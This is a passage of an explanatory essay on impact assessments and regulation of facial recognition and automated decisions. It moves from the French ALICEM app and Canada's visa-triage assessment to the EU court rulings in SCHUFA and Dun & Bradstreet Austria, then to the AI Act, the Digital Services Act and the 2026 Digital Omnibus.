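ALICEM did well on the test of means, because combining something a person has with something they are is a standard security technique. The criticisms concerned its implementation. The CNIL objected that users could not freely consent to facial recognition if they had no other way to obtain the digital identity. Offering an alternative would have solved that problem. Castelluccia and Le Métayer also asked why the app sent the video to a government server when the phone could probably make the comparison itself. They noted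 that the app checked the face only when the user opened the account, so later security depended on the app's code and the phone.

They objected that someone with a stolen passport might open an account with a faked video. They wrote that recognition systems had accepted such videos with a probability of more than 84%, citing *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2019). Korshunov and Marcel had tested two publicly available recognition systems, VGG and Facenet, but not ALICEM. They chose 32 people in pairs who looked alike, and used software to replace each person's face in the videos with a synthetic blend of the pair. Both systems made almost no errors on genuine videos. At the same settings, VGG accepted 85.62% of the higher-quality fakes and Facenet accepted 95.00%.

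The result shows that a system can be excellent at telling real people apart and still fail against fakes, but it does not give the probability that an attack on ALICEM would have succeeded. Korshunov and Marcel trained their better fakes on about 400 video frames of each person, which a passport thief might not have, and they did not try to produce a fake live during an app's identity check. Their detector also separated the better fakes from genuine videos with an error rate of 8.97%. In the method's terms, they established that the two research systems were weak, but the claim that ALICEM was also weak was testable and still needed a test.

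### Why they left a ban open

Castelluccia and Le Métayer took no general position on facial recognition because its uses differ too much for a single verdict. A phone that compares its owner's face with a stored image creates different risks from a police search of all the faces in a square. They also wanted people who disagree to be able to use their method, consistent with their earlier view that the public should settle political questions.

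*Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* calls for a general debate in which a total or partial ban remains possible. Individual assessments would follow only if that debate did not end in a complete ban. Assessing projects only one at a time could miss their combined effect. Each new use may look reasonable when its benefits are immediate and its harms vague, but a series of small extensions can produce a level of surveillance that nobody would have approved at the start.

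Because the method is neutral, it shows people where they disagree but gives them no rule for weighing anonymity against security. It also relies on the organisation behind a project to justify its choices, and that organisation has an interest in comparing its plan with weak alternatives. Castelluccia and Le Métayer try to limit this by involving citizens in identifying and judging the impacts. They also ask that field trials follow a strict protocol, with a time limit and criteria fixed in advance, and ideally with approval from an independent third party.

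The two authors later helped gather evidence on actual uses of facial recognition, as part of the group that wrote *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (Christakis, Bannelier et al., 2022). The report began a series of six reports built around 25 detailed cases.

### Do published assessments make operators answerable?

*Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* cites the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) as an example of an official framework. A department answers a standard questionnaire about its system, and the weighted score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines which safeguards the system needs.

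The country's immigration department, IRCC, published an AIA for a system that sorts visitor visa applications. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applicants, and an officer then checks whether they are admissible and makes the final decision. The system cannot refuse anyone. IRCC's *Question Period Note* records that the department had used such analytics for applications from China and India since 2018. The Open Government Portal dates the assessment's release to 21 January 2022. Three days later, IRCC (2022) announced that the system would cover all visitor visa applications from abroad. This left little time for the public to comment before the agency committed itself, as AI Now had wanted.

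In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the assessment with applicants' experiences. They analysed the published AIA and a review of the system by Canada's National Research Council, then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They grouped the posts by topic with software, then read those in the three groups specifically about visitor visas.

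IRCC rated the system's impact as moderate and reported bias tests, audit trails and consultations with academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office. But many of the supporting documents were not public, so outsiders could not check these claims. Only 9 of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions called for a long answer. The outside review concentrated on the modelling method. IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that the review dates from 2018 and does not cover everything in the government's 2019 directive on automated decisions. The review therefore predates the model that IRCC introduced in 2022 for countries other than China and India.

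Das and colleagues found three mismatches between the assessment and what applicants described:

- The reviewers praised the model as transparent, but applicants still had to guess what officers wanted. One person asked why C$1,500 had not been enough for a friend with a four-hour layover.
- IRCC presented the rules as uniform, while applicants suspected that nationality and previous visas affected their treatment.
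- IRCC judged that the system had little or no impact on people's rights and freedoms, whereas applicants described how waiting disrupted jobs, weddings and care for relatives.

Das and colleagues show that a published assessment can satisfy a reviewer and still leave an applicant unable to understand a decision, but their evidence does not establish that the assessment failed. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, deleted posts were missing, and only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas. The posters could not tell how the system had handled their applications. Officers, not the system, issued the refusals, and delays can have many causes. Das and colleagues did not compare the department's conduct with and without an assessment, so they could not measure whether the AIA had improved it.

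*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, warns that the impacts an assessment measures may not match the harms people suffer. The waiting people complained about may be one such harm. If a questionnaire gives little weight to delay, a department can answer every question honestly and still miss what matters most to applicants.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer would address part of this through independent oversight. In *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* they ask operators to keep secure records of how they use a system, for what purpose and with whose authorisation. As in their 2019 proposals, an independent body would supervise operators, with penalties to enforce compliance. In the Canadian case, such a body could read the unpublished bias tests, check whether applicants of some nationalities wait longer than others with similar applications, and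 order a new review when the department extends the system to more countries.

Like any audit, such an inspection would not tell individual applicants why they were refused. If the law allowed checks only against the questionnaire, an inspector might not notice harm from delay. The inspecting body would need the power to question the assessment's categories as well as its answers, and to hear from the people affected, many of whom live abroad and cannot vote in Canada.

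## What EU law adopted, from 2021 to December 2026

In August 2021 Castelluccia joined the board of the CNIL, an oversight agency that can inspect systems that process personal data and fine the organisations responsible. The CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025) describes a board of 18 members, including judges, members of parliament and outside experts. Members serve for five years, except the parliamentarians, who serve until their elected mandate ends. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists Castelluccia as the member responsible for artificial intelligence. According to MLex's *French data regulator appoints five new board members* (2026), the terms of Castelluccia and four colleagues expired on 2 August 2026, and their successors took their seats that day.

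The board gives opinions on draft laws and adopts guidance. A smaller committee imposes the fines, and the 2025 list of its members does not include Castelluccia. Because the board acts collectively, its positions are not evidence of his own views. During his term, the CNIL (2025) published recommendations on developing AI under the GDPR, began research on explainability, and joined a project to build software that tests whether an AI model processes personal data.

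The 2019 study called for oversight agencies to have money and expertise. In 2025 the CNIL had 303 staff, received 20,150 complaints and carried out 323 inspections. Its AI service had six people. The government planned to make the CNIL responsible for many high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment, migration and policing, but Parliament had not confirmed this as of May 2026. The CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, wrote that new European laws had greatly increased its workload but that it had received no extra staff or equipment.

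Castelluccia's main publications from his term are the reports on facial recognition that he wrote with Le Métayer and others. Christakis and colleagues state that this work began before his appointment and was independent of the CNIL. The reports cover identification, tracking, authentication (under the name "verification") and face analysis, which infers traits such as age or emotion.

Castelluccia's most direct statement on online manipulation, *From Dataveillance to Datapulation* (2020), dates from before he joined the board. He used "datapulation" to mean personalised manipulation that relies on data about people and works against their interests. Under a scheme he borrowed from computer security, an attacker can extract information about how someone thinks, bias the person's decisions, or confuse the person too much to decide well. The methods include false news, messages that exploit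 a psychological weakness, and "dark patterns", interface designs that make tasks such as changing a privacy setting needlessly hard.

One of his examples is an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 600,000 users. People who saw more negative posts wrote more negative posts. The experiment measured only the wording of posts, so it is weak evidence that a platform can change a vote or a purchase. He also cites more direct evidence from a study of search rankings, which found that reordering the results shifted the preferences of undecided voters. *From Dataveillance to Datapulation* concludes that technical defences will not be enough and that the law should probably prohibit some manipulative techniques.

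### When a credit score is a decision

The 2019 study left open how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay, by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information to lenders and made no decisions itself. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so the applicant went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court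 of Justice in Luxembourg.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the result of a calculation.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score by automated profiling.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

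The Court also wanted to close a gap in applicants' access to an explanation. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender, which generally does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

This largely addresses the worry about the loan officer who clicks "confirm" on every refusal, since the agency's score can now fall under Article 22 whatever the officer does. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency therefore needs one of the article's exceptions, and it usually has no contract with the people it scores. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a German statute authorised the scoring, but expressed serious doubts that the statute was compatible with the GDPR.

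The test still depends on facts that an applicant cannot easily see. A bank that treats the score as one factor among several might not "draw strongly" on it, and someone would have to examine many of the bank's decisions to find out.

### What explanation a company owes

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. The customer sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

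In February 2025 the Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It reasoned, as Castelluccia and Le Métayer had, that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The Court suggested that an agency might explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

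Austrian law generally denied access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court rejected this blanket approach. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The 2019 study had proposed much the same arrangement.

Together the two judgments settle most of the old dispute in favour of the more generous reading of the GDPR. Unlike French law on administrative decisions, they do not give everyone the weights in a scoring formula. They also do little for someone refused by a person who seriously considered the file, because the right to this information is firmly established only for decisions covered by Article 22.

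### The AI Act compared with the proposals

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It prohibits a few uses of AI, and its main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems in listed areas, such as credit scoring, recruitment, education, policing and justice, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The "provider", which is the scoring company in the credit example, develops the system or sells it under its own name. The "deployer", which is the bank, uses it.

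The Act covers fewer systems than the 2019 study's term "algorithmic decision system" does. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. If officials wrote every rule in a benefits formula, the formula will normally fall outside the Act, however much harm it does.

| Subject | Castelluccia and Le Métayer | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | An AIA for any system that may significantly affect people, preferably published | AI Act, Article 27: a FRIA by public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers |
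| Checks on the system | Independent certification, compulsory in fields such as justice and healthcare | Article 43: conformity assessment, which most providers in the listed areas make themselves |
| Explanation | The default, with exceptions that the operator must justify | Article 86: a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems |
| Inspection | Access to source code and training data | Article 74: access to data and documents, and to source code under conditions |
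| Penalties | Sanctions for operators who break the rules | Article 99: fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Prohibited uses | Public debate first, with bans possible | Article 5: a list of banned practices |
| Research | Confidential access to large private datasets | Digital Services Act, Article 40: access to data from the largest platforms and search engines |

Similarities between EU law and the study for the Parliament do not show that the study influenced the law. The AI Act's recitals cite the 2019 ethics guidelines of a Commission expert group but do not mention the study.

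### Assessment and certification

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must describe how the deployer will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and can build on an existing DPIA.

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) differs from the algorithmic impact assessment mainly in who must carry it out. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI needs a FRIA, and so does a public employment office that ranks jobseekers. A private company that uses the same software to reject job applicants does not, unless it provides a public service. Castelluccia and Le Métayer would have included the company, because they looked at the effect on the person.

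The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, but does not have to publish the assessment. Only deployers that are public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database, which is open to the public except for areas such as policing and migration. A bank's customers therefore have no right to see even a summary. The assessment receives more external scrutiny than a DPIA usually does, but less than the 2019 study recommended.

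The Act differs more from the proposals on certification. In most of the listed areas, Article 43 lets providers check their own systems against the Act's requirements. An outside body must examine a biometric system if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards, or if none exist. Products such as medical devices follow their own sector's rules, which often require an outside examination.

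The Act departs furthest from the proposals on justice. A tool like COMPAS would probably be high-risk in the EU, but its developer could carry out the conformity assessment itself, instead of the independent certifier that the 2019 study recommended. The argument for self-assessment is that few outside bodies had experience of auditing AI, and that compulsory audits would have been slow and expensive. But a developer that has misunderstood its tool's weaknesses is likely to repeat the mistake when it assesses the tool.

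The Act does more about systems that change. A provider must monitor a system after sale and repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

### Explanations, inspections and fines

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. It omits the GDPR's troublesome condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing, so the right can apply even when a loan officer was really involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the role the system played and the main elements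 of the decision.

How much detail Article 86 requires is uncertain. "Your credit score was low, and we gave it great weight" might describe the system's role without telling the applicant what lowered the score. The Court's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports a fuller answer, but the Court was interpreting a different law. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, so applicants and banks may first have to work out which law covers them.

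Article 74 comes close to the 2019 proposal on regulators' access. Market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess the system's compliance and if tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Officials must keep what they see confidential. Source code alone reveals little, so putting tests first is sensible, provided that companies cannot use the condition to delay an inspection.

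Prohibited practices carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones.

The €15 million fine in Article 99 covers the deployer's general obligations but not the FRIA or the duty to explain, a gap that matters for accountability. Each member state must therefore decide how to penalise a bank that skips its FRIA. Member states also decide whether to fine public authorities at all, although these are the largest group that must carry out a FRIA.

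### Prohibited uses

The original prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. One bans AI that uses subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

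Castelluccia had thought a ban of this kind was probably necessary, but this one would miss many of the techniques he described. A dark pattern that hides a privacy menu may do too little harm to any one user to be covered. Search results that nudge undecided voters might seriously harm an election without identifiably injuring anyone. The Digital Services Act partly fills the gap by forbidding online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

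Article 5 also restricts real-time remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, as events happen. Police may use it in publicly accessible places only to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand.

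The distinctions that Christakis and colleagues draw help show that the ban does not cover a phone that verifies its owner's face or a shop that searches for known shoplifters, though the GDPR restricts the use and storage of biometric data. Police who search recorded video face lighter conditions. In the invented train project from the 2020 method, police cameras that scanned everyone on the platform would fall under the ban unless an exception applied. The gates are harder to classify. Matching a traveller to a reservation is verification, but the gates also check the same photograph against a police database, and lawyers could argue about whether a person who stops at a gate is actively involved.

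The legislators thus chose a partial ban with exceptions, an outcome that Castelluccia and Le Métayer had left open.

### Researchers' access to data

The Digital Services Act gives researchers part of the access that the 2019 study recommended. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The research must concern risks to society, such as effects on elections or fundamental rights, or the platform's measures against those risks. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide access. Detailed rules for these requests have applied since October 2025.

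A platform can ask for changes if disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. Researchers can also study publicly accessible data under a simpler procedure. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 does not cover banks, insurers or recruitment companies, although their decisions can affect people more than a social media feed does. The EU has also not adopted the study's proposal for a general right to reverse-engineer systems to detect bias.

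### One law or many

Castelluccia and Le Métayer preferred regulating sector by sector and waiting until legislators understood the problem. The EU instead passed one law for many sectors. A single law lets a scoring company follow the same requirements when it sells to banks in different countries, and it covers fields without a strong regulator, such as recruitment. It also prevents regulatory gaps when one tool is used in several industries.

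The case for sectoral rules is that the same requirement can mean different things in different fields. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but the appropriate error rate for detecting tumours can't be used to set the one for ranking job applicants, so someone who knows the field must set each rate. The Act partly reflects this argument. Although it applies to all sectors, much of its enforcement is divided by sector. Medical devices remain within their existing approval system, and financial regulators supervise banks. France planned to divide enforcement among several bodies, including the CNIL, the consumer protection authority and the media regulator.

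Events since 2021 give some support to waiting before legislating. ChatGPT appeared while the Act was under negotiation, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models, which were missing from the original proposal. The technical standards that providers need to check their systems were then late. But waiting also has drawbacks. Until December 2023, credit agencies could deny that they were making decisions, and the Court of Justice could close that gap only because one applicant kept litigating.

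### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the areas the Act lists from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply without standards that were still missing.

The delay affects the compared provisions differently. Banks and public bodies need not complete a FRIA until December 2027, and conformity assessment has little practical effect until providers must meet the underlying requirements. Articles 74 and 86 are in another chapter of the Act, but regulators and applicants can hardly use them in full before the rules on high-risk systems apply. Regulators can already impose fines for prohibited practices. The amendment also extended Article 5 to ban AI "nudification"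 apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Postponing the duties also means that more systems are exempt from them, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model in mid-2027 may therefore be able to use it for years without a fundamental rights impact assessment. Existing systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

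The amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In its separate Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission suggested rewriting the article so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier for lenders to use. A newsletter from the law firm DWF (2026) listed a joint opinion on the proposal by the EU's data protection bodies. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the change had become law.

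Regulators continue to enforce the GDPR's existing rules. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, working with the CNIL, fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions.
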